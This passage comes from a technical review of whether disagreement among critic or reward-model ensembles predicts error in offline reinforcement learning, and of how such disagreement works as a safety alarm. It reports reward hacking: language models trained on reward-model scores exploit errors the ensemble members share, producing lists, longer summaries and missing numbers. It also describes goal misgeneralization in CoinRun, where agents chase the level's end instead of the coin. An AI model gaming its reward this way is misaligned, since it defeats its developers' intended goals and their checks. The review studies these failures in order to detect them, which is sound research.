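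On Hopper's medium dataset, disagreement without this term rose quickly and then swung between enormous values. With the term, it rose at first, levelled off and slowly fell. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign of better uncertainty estimates, but a steadier standard deviation is not necessarily more accurate. The term also helps independently of disagreement. It keeps the policy near the data, where the policy is less likely to choose an action whose value all the critics overestimate, but this protection weakens as the term fades.

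## How closely disagreement follows error in experiments

To check whether disagreement predicts error, researchers have to measure the error. This takes a lot of work for critics, because the true value of an action is the average return over many complete runs from the same state. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from networks whose errors are easier to measure, such as those that predict a robot's next state or score a language model's output.

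### Predicting a robot's next state

Model-based offline algorithms train an ensemble of networks on recorded transitions to predict the next state and the reward. The policy then learns from transitions the networks simulate, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward where the predictions look unreliable. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, so a penalty can use the spread of the means, the predicted variances, or both. Lu, Ball and colleagues compared several such penalties with the true prediction error in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

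Lu and colleagues first tested how well the penalties transfer to new data. They trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and evaluated it on datasets that other policies had collected with the same robot. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the predicted and true next states.

Their second test used the situations a policy finds when it exploits the ensemble's mistakes:

1. Train policies inside the learned model for 500 iterations, from four random seeds and without any penalty.
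2. Run the policies in the real simulator, and keep the five whose returns the model overestimates most.
3. Let these policies generate trajectories in the learned model, and record every penalty at each step.
4. Load each of the resulting states and actions into the real simulator, and compare its next state with the predicted one.

The table gives Spearman rank correlations between penalty and error, averaged over the datasets for each robot.

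| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | Hopper, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation (spread and predicted variance) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Ensemble disagreement ranks errors well in these tests. The linear correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and the error was lower, between 0.52 and 0.64, so a straight line would explain about 27 to 41 percent of the variation in the error. Neither the ranking tests nor the linear correlation measures calibration or coverage.

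The measure in the last row of the table doesn't use disagreement, but it ranks errors almost as well as the measure in the second row, which uses only disagreement. Because the simulator is deterministic, the variance that a network predicts reflects its own poor fit, not real noise. It therefore seems possible to get much of the ranking without comparing networks.

Lu and colleagues also found that the successful penalties correlated more strongly with prediction error than with distance from the data, and could be low for transitions far from the dataset. This is encouraging because a detector should distinguish sound extrapolation from guesses. But on HalfCheetah, the correlation fell by about 0.2 when policies exploited the model, and the researchers call for penalties that detect such errors better.

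The exploiting policies had also trained without a penalty on disagreement, so their training did not discourage it. Policies trained with the penalty would tend to select errors that the networks share, but the test did not include any.

The results may not carry over to critics, because they concern errors in next states, not values. An error of a centimetre hardly matters in the middle of the corridor, but at the ledge it can determine whether the robot falls. The networks also learn from true next states, while a critic learns from targets that contain estimates. A next state also has many components, so a poor prediction is unlikely to be close on all of them by luck. A value is a single number, for which Rasmussen and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.55 even with correct uncertainties.

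### Ranking among equally unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement and error can correlate highly over a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs just because both are larger on the unfamiliar ones. Suppose two familiar actions have disagreements of 1 and 2 and errors of 2 and 1, while two unfamiliar actions have disagreements of 9 and 10 and errors of 20 and 10. Within each pair, the action with more disagreement has less error, but the rank correlation across all four actions is 0.6.

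*Perturb and Correct* (2026) separates its test data by distance from the training data, using the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah. It reports the rank correlation between predicted variance and squared error at each distance:

| Robot and method | Familiar | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, deep ensemble | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah, deep ensemble | 0.39 | 0.61 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
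| Ant, the paper's own method | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Far from the data, the deep ensemble's variance was almost no help in identifying the worst predictions. The paper's own method, which creates an ensemble from an already trained network, did much better on Ant, though it also did worse farther from the data. An offline policy often has to choose among several untried actions in the same state, so correlations like those in the last two columns may be more relevant than correlations over mixed data.

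The number of independent test trajectories also affects the measured correlation. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts 45 state variables of a robot. With four independent trajectories, disagreement correlated positively with the one-step error for only 23 of the 45 variables, no better than chance. With 20 trajectories, the number rose to 44, and the average correlation was 0.66. Steps from the same trajectory resemble one another, so thousands of steps from a few trajectories provide less evidence than the same number of independent steps would.

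The same paper also tested calibration and coverage, including for the noise that the networks predict. A standard deviation of the right size would cover about 68 percent of normally distributed errors. The predicted noise was too small by a factor of 1,827 for one-step predictions and 20,669 for predictions 368 steps ahead. A penalty that treated it as the likely size of the error would therefore be close to zero.

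In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 networks to approximate the solutions of physics problems. Their ensembles could accurately describe the error averaged over many test inputs while giving unreliable error ranges for individual inputs. Starting weights often accounted for the largest share of the variation in average error. But ensembles that varied only the starting weights could underestimate the uncertainty, because the choice of training data also mattered, especially for individual predictions. These networks solve a different problem from critics, but most critics in offline ensembles also differ mainly in their starting weights.

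### Critics compared with observed returns

In their RE-SAC paper, Zhang and colleagues compared critics' estimates with the rewards that followed. After training each algorithm on four simulated robots, they ran 50 episodes. At each step, they recorded every critic's estimate and calculated the discounted sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode. If disagreement identified the estimates that were too high, subtracting a multiple of it from the estimates should have brought them closer to these returns.

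It did not. The table gives the average absolute error over the four robots.

| Algorithm | Mean estimate | Lower confidence bound | Smallest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 43.0 | 43.5 | 43.3 |
| TD3 | 33.8 | 34.9 | 34.2 |
| RE-SAC, main version | 49.1 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| RE-SAC, shared minimum target | 25.0 | 25.8 | 25.7 |

The mean also did best for the other two algorithms in the comparison. The differences are small, though, and all the estimates come from a single random seed.

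A bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues rescaled each algorithm's estimates to have the same mean and standard deviation as the observed returns. Suppose a critic predicts 110, 120 and 130 for returns of 10, 20 and 30. After rescaling, its error is zero, although every estimate was 100 too high. The comparison therefore leaves out overall overestimation, the main error a lower bound should correct. Once the average estimate matches the average return, subtracting a penalty can easily make the average estimate too low.

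The states also came from each algorithm's own policy, after training in which the agent could collect new data, so they were probably much more familiar than the untried actions that cause problems in offline training. Subtracting disagreement did not improve predictions under these conditions. The comparison does not directly test ranking, calibration or coverage, because it does not compare the size of the disagreement with the size of the error.

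More accurate critics did not always accompany better policies either. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues selected the most accurate critic for each state in hindsight. The average error of the selected critics was 82.1 for RE-SAC's main version and 30.2 for the version with a shared minimum target. But the main version had an average return of 19,661, the highest of the methods they ran with five seeds, while the shared-target version had a return of 10,618 with its one seed.

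A critic can predict returns accurately and still be a poor guide to choosing actions. One reason, seen in a wildfire simulation, is that it can misjudge how much the actions differ. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) evaluates critics for teams of ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The critics explained 91 to 95 percent of the variation in returns. The simulation can also replay the same moment with each of 20 possible actions to measure how much an action changes the outcome. On this measure, the critics' errors were about 9 to 16 times as large as the errors from giving every action the same value. Each critic was tested on 64 cases. In 19 to 47 of them, all 20 actions led to equal returns in every replay, but the critic still rated the actions differently.

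These critics did not form an ensemble, but the result matters for testing one. Returns can vary mostly because some situations are better than others, whatever the agent does next. A correlation between disagreement and return errors across situations may therefore not show that disagreement helps to compare actions in one situation. Measuring the differences between actions can take many replays. For one of the wildfire critics, even 256 replays per action left too much noise to meet the precision that the researchers had set in advance.

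Other work on critics compares disagreement with variation between training runs, which is easier to measure than true error. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two critics per run on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten runs for each task. The difference between the two critics early in training predicted how much the estimates varied between runs after training, with an R² of 0.77. Two critics in one run can therefore substitute for several separate runs, at least for comparing tasks. But both quantities measure spread, so neither would reveal an overestimate common to all ten runs.

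Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the size of the uncertainty estimate in *CARE-VI* on artificial noise. Their algorithm uses the difference between two critics to decide how many candidate actions to keep when it computes a Bellman target. This difference does not reveal noise that both critics share, so Zou and colleagues add a fixed minimum uncertainty of 0.05. The resulting bounds held in all their checks with normally distributed noise, including noise common to both critics. These checks test coverage, but the researchers chose the noise themselves, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the independent part. In a real task, the size of the shared error is unknown, so the designer has no comparable way to set the minimum.

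Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured the linear correlation between the disagreement of value ensembles and value error, but only for fixed policies on simple simulated tasks. Such published tests appear to be rare. A convincing test for offline learning would use critics trained on a fixed dataset, actions that the policy prefers but the dataset lacks, many runs from each starting point, and errors measured on the original scale.

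### Reward models from one pretrained network

Researchers can measure errors more easily in a similar problem with language models. A reward model is a network, usually a modified language model, that learns to score texts from people's choices between pairs of them. Developers then train another language model to produce texts with high scores. Like an actor trained on a critic, this model may find texts that the reward model scores too highly.

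Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles by copying one pretrained language model several times. They gave each copy a new random final layer, then trained the whole copy on a different random half of a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that the predicted probability that people would prefer a summary roughly matched how often they did.

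In one test of disagreement, the ensemble chose which comparisons to learn from. If disagreement follows error, favouring comparisons on which the members disagree should require fewer labels than random selection. With 4,096 labels and five seeds, none of the methods tested was significantly better than random selection. In an earlier study, a similar approach helped in about three quarters of the simulated robot and Atari tasks.

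The poor result could have come from the way the methods chose examples, so Gleave and Irving also measured error directly. They trained a separate model on all the human comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth, drew artificial labels from them, and trained ensembles on some of these labels. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with 3 members and rose to at most 0.36, with 42 members.

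This tests how well disagreement ranks predictions by error, and the ranking was weak even though the average predictions were well calibrated. Both results can hold because people often differ over which summary is better. An ensemble can correctly give a comparison a probability near 50 percent, while its members' disagreement is still a poor guide to which of its predictions are wrong.

A correlation of 0.36 does not by itself show that the ensemble was at fault, since even correct uncertainties gave only 0.31 in one of Rasmussen and colleagues' simulations. The failure to choose useful examples makes that explanation more likely. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

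In experiments, the correlation between disagreement and error rose with the size of the ensemble, which suggests that thousands of members might be enough for disagreement to follow error closely. Some of that rise is to be expected, though, because a spread calculated from three members is very noisy. Even a very large ensemble would also miss errors that its members share.

### Changing the pretraining seed

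Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether sharing a pretrained model makes ensemble members too similar. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and determined which part of the training text each model saw. They then trained each model five times on each task with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. An ensemble could therefore consist of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, or five that shared a pretrained model and differed only in the final training.

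Before comparing scores, Eisenstein and colleagues had to give the models a common zero point, because training on comparisons determines only the difference between two replies' scores. One model might score two replies at 5 and 3, and another at −1 and −3. The models agree about which reply is better and by how much, but their scores for the first reply have a standard deviation of 3. The researchers added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of a model's scores for the two replies towards zero, since disagreement between scores could otherwise be meaningless.

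The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they differed when used to pick the best of 64 summaries. For the largest models, with about 3 billion parameters, the chosen summary scored 2.21 points above an average one according to the model that picked it. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed and 1.68 when scored by models with a different seed. Two models picked the same summary 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26 percent if they did not. Models with the same pretraining seed therefore shared more of each other's overestimates.

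The next table shows how often the selected text beat a text from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. The selected text was either a summary of a post, chosen from 64 candidates, or a helpful assistant's reply, chosen from 32.

| Reward model or ensemble | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different final-training seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
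| Different final-training seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did best, but subtracting the standard deviation from the mean did not improve on the mean alone in either task. Subtracting it helped slightly only in some tests with smaller models. With the smallest models, for example, it raised the success rate on summaries from 72.1 to 73.1 percent for ensembles with different pretraining seeds.

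These experiments measure whether an ensemble selects better texts. They do not test how closely its disagreement follows its error, whether in ranking, calibration or coverage. The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles and may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore checked the results with another language model that was not trained on those comparisons. In this check, ensembles again did better than single models, but there were more cases in which further training made the texts worse.

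Ensembles reduced the drop in scores under stronger optimization but did not prevent it. In one test, the researchers trained a language model on either one of the smallest reward models or the average score of five with different pretraining seeds. A penalty kept the language model close to its original behaviour. When they reduced the penalty's weight from 0.03 to 0.01, the larger reward model's score for the summaries fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with the single reward model and from −0.34 to −0.82 with the ensemble.

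### Errors that all the reward models shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that language models developed when they trained on the reward models' scores. They found five that even an ensemble with different pretraining seeds did not prevent:

- **Lists.** About half of the assistant's replies took the form of a list, compared with roughly 8 percent of the replies in the human comparisons. In those comparisons, lists were about as common among rejected replies as among preferred ones.
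- **Length.** Summaries of posts became about twice as long. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the reward models extended that preference far beyond the examples.
- **Copying.** The longest sequence that a summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- **Brevity.** When the reward models judged whether summaries of news articles were factually correct, the summaries became very short.
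- **Missing numbers.** The summaries of news articles also left out numerical details, which could have been wrong.

The separate reward models encouraged the same habits as the ensemble, so neither averaging their scores nor penalizing their disagreement could remove the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected texts, but underestimate it far from the training examples. Training pushes the language model's outputs far from those examples, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. This is the best-documented case of a policy exploiting errors that an ensemble's members share, and it occurred even though the members had been pretrained separately.

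Later work has mostly changed how the members are combined. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared three ways of combining four reward models with different seeds. On human comparisons of helpful replies, the mean score picked the preferred reply 55.0 percent of the time, the lowest score 54.8 percent, and the mean with a penalty for disagreement 54.6 percent. A single model did so 44.6 percent of the time. All three combinations were only slightly more accurate than chance, which is 50 percent. Nearly all of the benefit again came from using several models, and none came from penalizing their disagreement.

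Fu and Xue's own method trains several specialized parts inside one reward model and then merges their weights, so no disagreement remains to measure. Its best version reached 57.6 percent. When language models trained on the merged model's scores, a larger reward model generally rated their texts higher than texts from language models trained on the ensembles' scores, but the ratings still fell after peaking. The larger model learned from the same human preferences, so the comparison may miss errors that all the reward models share.

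*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the same limit mathematically for groups of AI judges. The judges' scores and disagreement cannot identify an error that they all share and that varies with the response, unless an outside reference or a further assumption about the errors is available. Trusted human ratings of some of the new texts could provide that reference, but an offline agent has none for actions it has not tried.

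### Comparing a model with a value function

An agent can also obtain several estimates of a value without training several critics. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use an agent that has one value function and one learned model of its environment. The value function v gives a direct estimate for a state. The agent can also use the model to predict k steps ahead, add up the discounted rewards, and apply the value function to the state it reaches:

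estimate k = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k v(s_k)

If the model and the value function were both correct, all of these estimates would be equal on average, so a large standard deviation among them may be a sign that at least one of the two is wrong.

In the opening example, the value function would assign 9 to the corridor and 10 to the ledge, and the policy would jump. The direct estimate for the corridor is then 9, and predicting one step ahead gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the first two estimates agree. The third estimate, from two steps ahead, depends on what the model predicts for the jump. If it predicts a reward of −4 and the end of the episode, the third estimate is 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, and the standard deviation of the three is 5.9. But the model has no data on jumps either. If it predicts a reward of 10, all three estimates are 9, although the true value of walking and then jumping is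 −4.5.

A model and a value function can therefore be consistent with each other and both be wrong, just as several critics can. The risk seems greatest when the value function learns only from the model's predictions, because training then directly makes the two consistent. One of the agents that Filos and colleagues tested learns this way.

Filos and colleagues found that inconsistency was higher in unfamiliar states. On five video games with randomly generated levels, it was low on the training levels and higher on new ones. As the agent trained on more levels, inconsistency on the new levels fell and the agent's scores there rose. Inconsistency also worked about as well for exploration as an explicit ensemble of value functions. On a walking task with rare rewards, agents using inconsistency earned 330 and those using the ensemble earned 280, compared with 80 for the original agent, over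 three runs each. The experiments did not compare inconsistency with measured value error, so they do not establish how well it ranks errors.

### Detecting unfamiliar actions directly

If disagreement mostly reflects distance from the data, a designer could measure that distance instead. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with diffusion models, networks that learn to remove random noise from examples. Its method, DOSER, adds noise to an action, then uses a diffusion model trained on the dataset to restore the action, given the state. If the restored action is far from the original, the original is probably unfamiliar. At the ledge, a model that has seen only stopping would tend to turn a noisy jump into a stop. DOSER flags an action when this distance exceeds a set percentile of the distances for recorded actions.

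Wang and colleagues compared this detector, a diffusion model, with an ensemble of models that predict the next state. In their test, an agent moves along a line from −10 to 10 in steps of at most 1 and gets a higher reward the closer it is to 0. The diffusion model separated recorded from unrecorded actions well, while the ensemble often assigned low uncertainty to unrecorded actions.

This may not be a failure of the ensemble, although the researchers count it as one. If the next position is simply the old position plus the step, networks can learn the rule from a few kinds of step and apply it correctly to others. Low disagreement would then be justified, much as Lu and colleagues found that uncertainty could rightly be low far from the data. The test doesn't show which method is better at recognizing wrong predictions, because it only measures how well they recognize unfamiliar actions.

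DOSER uses a learned model to predict the state that an unfamiliar action would lead to. It penalizes the action if that state is unfamiliar or has a lower value than the state the best recorded action would lead to, and otherwise raises the action's value. On nine D4RL robot datasets, DOSER averaged 93.2, close to the 92.9 that Upadhyay lists for EDAC. A version that penalized all unfamiliar actions averaged 91.6, so most of the performance did not depend on telling good unfamiliar actions from bad ones. DOSER relies on a value function and the learned model to tell them apart, and has no separate check for errors in either.

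A test on robots that follow written instructions also found that one network can do as well as two. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) ranks tasks by a policy's average uncertainty and compares that ranking with the policy's failure rates.

| Uncertainty score | Policies needed | Rank correlation with failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance | 1 | 0.77 ± 0.08 |
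| Best of four disagreement scores | 2 | 0.75 ± 0.12 |
| Weakest of four disagreement scores | 2 | 0.37 ± 0.29 |
| Randomness of the policy's actions | 1 | 0.43 ± 0.16 |
| Randomness of the language model's output | 1 | −0.09 ± 0.19 |

Kernel variance generally grows as an input becomes less similar to the training examples. Its lead over the best disagreement score is well within the variation between the three seeds. The four disagreement scores differ from each other by much more, so how researchers measure disagreement can matter more than whether they use it. However, all of these correlations are for whole tasks, and averaging over a task hides how well a score ranks the individual actions within it.

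## Disagreement as an alarm in acting agents

An agent can also check its critics' disagreement while it acts. Before each action, it compares the spread of their estimates with a threshold. If the spread exceeds the threshold, the agent stops, switches to a simpler controller or asks for help. This alarm can work even if the disagreement is not calibrated, but it cannot catch an error that all the critics share.

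### Choosing a threshold

Designers usually set the threshold by running the trained agent in situations like those it trained on, recording the disagreement at every step, and choosing a value that few steps exceed. If they set it at the 99th percentile, 1 percent of these steps raise a false alarm. If steps were independent, an episode of 100 steps would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^100). In practice, high disagreement tends to last for several steps in a row, so the false alarms are concentrated in fewer episodes.

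An invented example of 1,000 decisions shows the trade-off. In 900 of them, the value estimate is sound. In 70, it is badly wrong and the critics tend to disagree. In the other 30, it is badly wrong but the critics agree as closely as they do on sound estimates.

| Threshold (standard deviation) | False alarms, of 900 | Missed errors with disagreement, of 70 | Missed shared errors, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
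| 1 | 270 | 0 | 21 |
| 2 | 90 | 7 | 27 |
| 4 | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| 8 | 0 | 49 | 30 |

The agent catches shared errors no more often than chance would. At a threshold of 1, it stops for 30 percent of the sound estimates and 30 percent of the shared errors, so stopping at random 30 percent of the time would catch just as many shared errors.

The designer can use familiar data to estimate only how many false alarms to expect. Most missed errors occur in situations that those data lack, so the designer has to choose a threshold without knowing the values in the last two columns.

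### Driving agents with a safe fallback

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an ensemble of 10 critics with prior functions to drive a truck on a simulated one-way highway. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the critics' estimates divided by their mean. In familiar traffic this ratio settled near 0.01, so they set the threshold at 0.02. The agent rules out every action above the threshold and takes the remaining one with the highest mean estimate. If no action remains, it stays in its lane and brakes hard.

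They then tested the agent in traffic that was not part of its training. With oncoming vehicles, the ratio was always above 0.2, ten times the threshold. In another test, a car had stopped 300 metres ahead and slower vehicles blocked the next lane. An ordinary DQN agent braked too late and hit the car. The ensemble's mean estimate was also highest for maintaining speed, but the ratio passed the threshold as soon as the car came within sensor range, and the truck braked in time.

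In a third test, a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second in the lane the truck needed for overtaking. The highest desired speed of any car in training was 35 metres per second. The DQN agent pulled out and caused a collision. The ensemble agent waited, because the ratio was above 0.025 for changing lanes and about 0.015 for staying behind the slow vehicle. The margin was narrow enough that a threshold of 0.03 might have let the truck pull out.

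Dividing by the mean makes the alarm least sensitive to large overestimates, the errors that matter most, because an overestimate raises the mean and so lowers the ratio. The five agreeing critics in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 1.1 and a mean of 50, which gives a ratio of 0.022. If their mean had been at the true value of 10, the same spread would have given 0.11.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) applied the method to crossing traffic in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*. The ratio averaged 0.04 in familiar episodes and its 99th percentile was 0.15, so they chose a threshold of 0.2. The trained agent still had occasional collisions in the familiar test episodes without the threshold, but none with it. In one of those collisions, disagreement had risen well before impact, while the agent was failing to brake.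 Hoel and colleagues suggest that such situations were so rare in training that the critics' estimates had not converged.

In training, the other cars had target speeds of 8 to 12 metres per second. When the researchers raised these to as much as 20, the threshold prevented most of the collisions, and the agent used its fallback more often as the cars drove faster. The fallback could brake twice as hard as the agent's ordinary actions, so some of the benefit may come from stronger braking.

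Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) measured the drawbacks of caution in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*. In this version, each member predicts the whole range of possible returns, so the agent can have separate limits on randomness in the outcome (a hidden car may or may not appear) and on disagreement between members. When either exceeds its limit, the truck stops before the intersection if it still can. The table gives results for 1,000 familiar episodes, averaged over five seeds.

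| Limit on randomness | Limit on disagreement | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 2.0 | none | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| 1.5 | none | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | none | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Adding the limit on disagreement removed the last few collisions and lengthened each crossing by 1.7 seconds. Tightening the limit on randomness until no collisions were left added 24 seconds.

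Without a limit on disagreement, collisions rose sharply when other cars drove at up to 25 metres per second instead of 15. A strict limit brought collisions close to zero, but the truck more often ran out of time before crossing. Detection was worse when the scale of the prior functions was too small or the ensemble had too few members. Neither setting much affected driving in familiar traffic, so a designer who tested the agent only there could easily miss a weak alarm.

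These tests favoured disagreement in one respect. The networks receive only a few numbers, but these include the speed and direction of other vehicles, so the unfamiliar part of each situation appeared directly in the input. The method also needs a safe fallback, and hard braking on a highway isn't always safe.

### UARL: approving a policy before use

Hoel and colleagues also suggest using disagreement to find situations that designers should add to the simulator. UARL (Uncertainty-Aware RL), the method that Danesh and colleagues developed for robots, does something similar before a policy goes into use:

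1. Collect data in an ordinary simulator and in an altered one, where a property such as the robot's mass varies more widely.
2. Train the critics to match their Bellman targets on the ordinary data and to miss them on the altered data.
3. Compute the critics' variance on a small dataset recorded in the new environment.
4. If the variance is below a threshold, deploy the policy. If not, treat the altered data as familiar, widen the variation and train again.

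For step 2, the training loss includes the penalty

exp(−(Q_i(s, a) − y_i)² / 2δ²)

where y_i is critic i's own target. The penalty is largest when the critic matches its target. With δ = 0.01, as in the experiments, it drops to about 1 percent of its maximum once the estimate is 0.03 away. It never compares the critics with one another, so they could all move up by 0.03 and still agree.

The summary of UARL's theory equates the critics' variance with their squared error and so leaves out the error of their mean. The claim therefore holds only if this mean equals the true value at every state and action that the check covers, in which case there would be little need for an alarm. That assumption is doubtful in a new environment. For example, a heavier robot may get less reward from the same action in the same state, and the critics have not trained on its rewards.

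Danesh and colleagues also argue that any change in the physics shifts the true values by at least a proportional amount, and that the variance of the critics' estimates will reliably reflect that shift. Neither step holds in general. The proof of the first step uses an upper limit on the effect of a change as if it were a lower limit. For example, changing the friction of a floor that the robot never touches would not change the true values. The second step fails because even a large shift in the true values does not alter the estimates of critics that have finished training. Their variance rises only if the new environment leads the robot to unfamiliar states or actions.

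The experiments are more encouraging. Danesh and colleagues made the simulated Ant robot up to ten times heavier. UARL's critics consistently showed more variance under unfamiliar masses than under familiar ones, while EDAC's did so only in some rounds of training. The threshold is less clear. One passage sets it at the 5th percentile of the variance in 100 familiar runs, which would flag 95 percent of those runs. Another uses a 95 percent interval, which is more plausible.

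Over three rounds of training, the variance on data from the new environment fell and the policy's returns there rose. Danesh and colleagues conclude that variance can be used as a proxy for performance. But training on more conditions should lower variance and raise returns anyway, so the trend is weak evidence that checking variance would detect a bad policy.

UARL was also tested on ANYmal, a real four-legged robot. The test began with ten recorded runs of a safe default policy. A new policy, trained in simulation with up to 1 kilogram added to or removed from the robot's body, failed the check. It passed after further training with up to 3 kilograms. The robot then carried a 3-kilogram load over concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo in 60-second trials without a failure.

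The approved policy clearly worked, but showing that the veto was right would require running the rejected policy too. The threshold also changed between the two checks, because the wider range of masses now counted as familiar. Since the ten runs came from the default policy, they may not include the states and actions that are most common under the new policy.

### A competent agent with the wrong goal

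An agent can also fail confidently in a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

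The critic made a similar mistake. On 950 images from the game, its value estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This error could not show up in training, because the coin was always at the end of the level. The agents' behaviour was also consistent across random seeds, so an ensemble of such critics would probably still agree when the coin was moved.

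Another weakness of an alarm based on critics is that a critic's estimates do not fully explain what the agent does. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level, while the policy had learned to move right. When the wall was made passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

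In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The expert chose the next action whenever the first agent asked. Requests were triggered by the first agent's uncertainty over actions, not by disagreement between value estimates. For example, it asked when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold taken from the training levels.

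In tests on 1,000 levels, five signals of this kind each led the agent to collect more coins than it did without help, with little difference among the five. But the agent asked for help mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. With a threshold that 20 percent of training steps would have crossed, it asked in about 20 percent of steps on the new levels, so overall it was about as certain with the coin moved as it had been in training.

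Asking at random times worked better than any of the five signals, probably because many of the requests came early enough for the expert to steer towards the coin. Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, which measures how far an input lies from the training data. It did about as well as random asking when they applied it to the agent's internal features. Hoel and colleagues compared agents that had alarms with agents that had none, so it is unclear how much of the benefit agents would have got from falling back at random times.

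To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two help-seeking policies on the levels with moved coins, which a designer could not normally do. One policy received the game's images and asked for help in 11.4 percent of steps with a coin in view and never without one. The other received only the original agent's internal features and asked in 6.1 percent of steps with a coin in view and 13.4 percent without, mostly near ledges. The agent's features therefore may not represent the coin at all.

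Trinh and colleagues did not test ensembles. If none of an ensemble's members represented the coin, moving the coin would not change their estimates, so an ensemble trained in the usual way would probably have missed the change too.

A follow-up by Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, covers 19 environments, again without value ensembles. It sets thresholds by simulating failure on the training levels, with an undertrained agent as the one that needs help and the fully trained agent as the expert. This lets the designer estimate the missed errors, which familiar data alone does not allow.

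In most environments, these thresholds did almost as well as thresholds chosen under the real test conditions. But in 10 of the 19 environments, a help-seeking policy trained under the test conditions did substantially better. The researchers conclude that comparing a single score with a threshold is too simple a rule. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several.

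### Training members to differ on new data

In the original CoinRun levels, "reach the end" and "get the coin" predict exactly the same rewards, so ordinary training gives the members of an ensemble no reason to differ. One remedy uses unlabelled data, here images from new levels without any rewards. Every member must still predict the known rewards, but an extra term in the loss rewards different predictions on the new images. Two members might end up like this:

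| Situation | Known reward | Member 1 ("reach the end") | Member 2 ("get the coin") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old level, halfway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old level, at the end with the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New level, halfway, at the coin | none | 0 | 1 |
| New level, at the end, no coin | none | 1 | 0 |

DivDis, one method of this kind, trains a network with several heads and penalizes the mutual information between their predictions on the unlabelled data. Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. UARL applies a related idea to critics, using data from altered simulations instead of the unlabelled images.

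Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea in *CoinRun* with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it separates the ensemble members. After ordinary training, the ACE agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and saved images without receiving any reward information. ACE used these images to produce two hypotheses about the reward, which turned out to be reaching the end and getting the coin. A person then looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and picked the right one. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two hypotheses instead of having a person choose.

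| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
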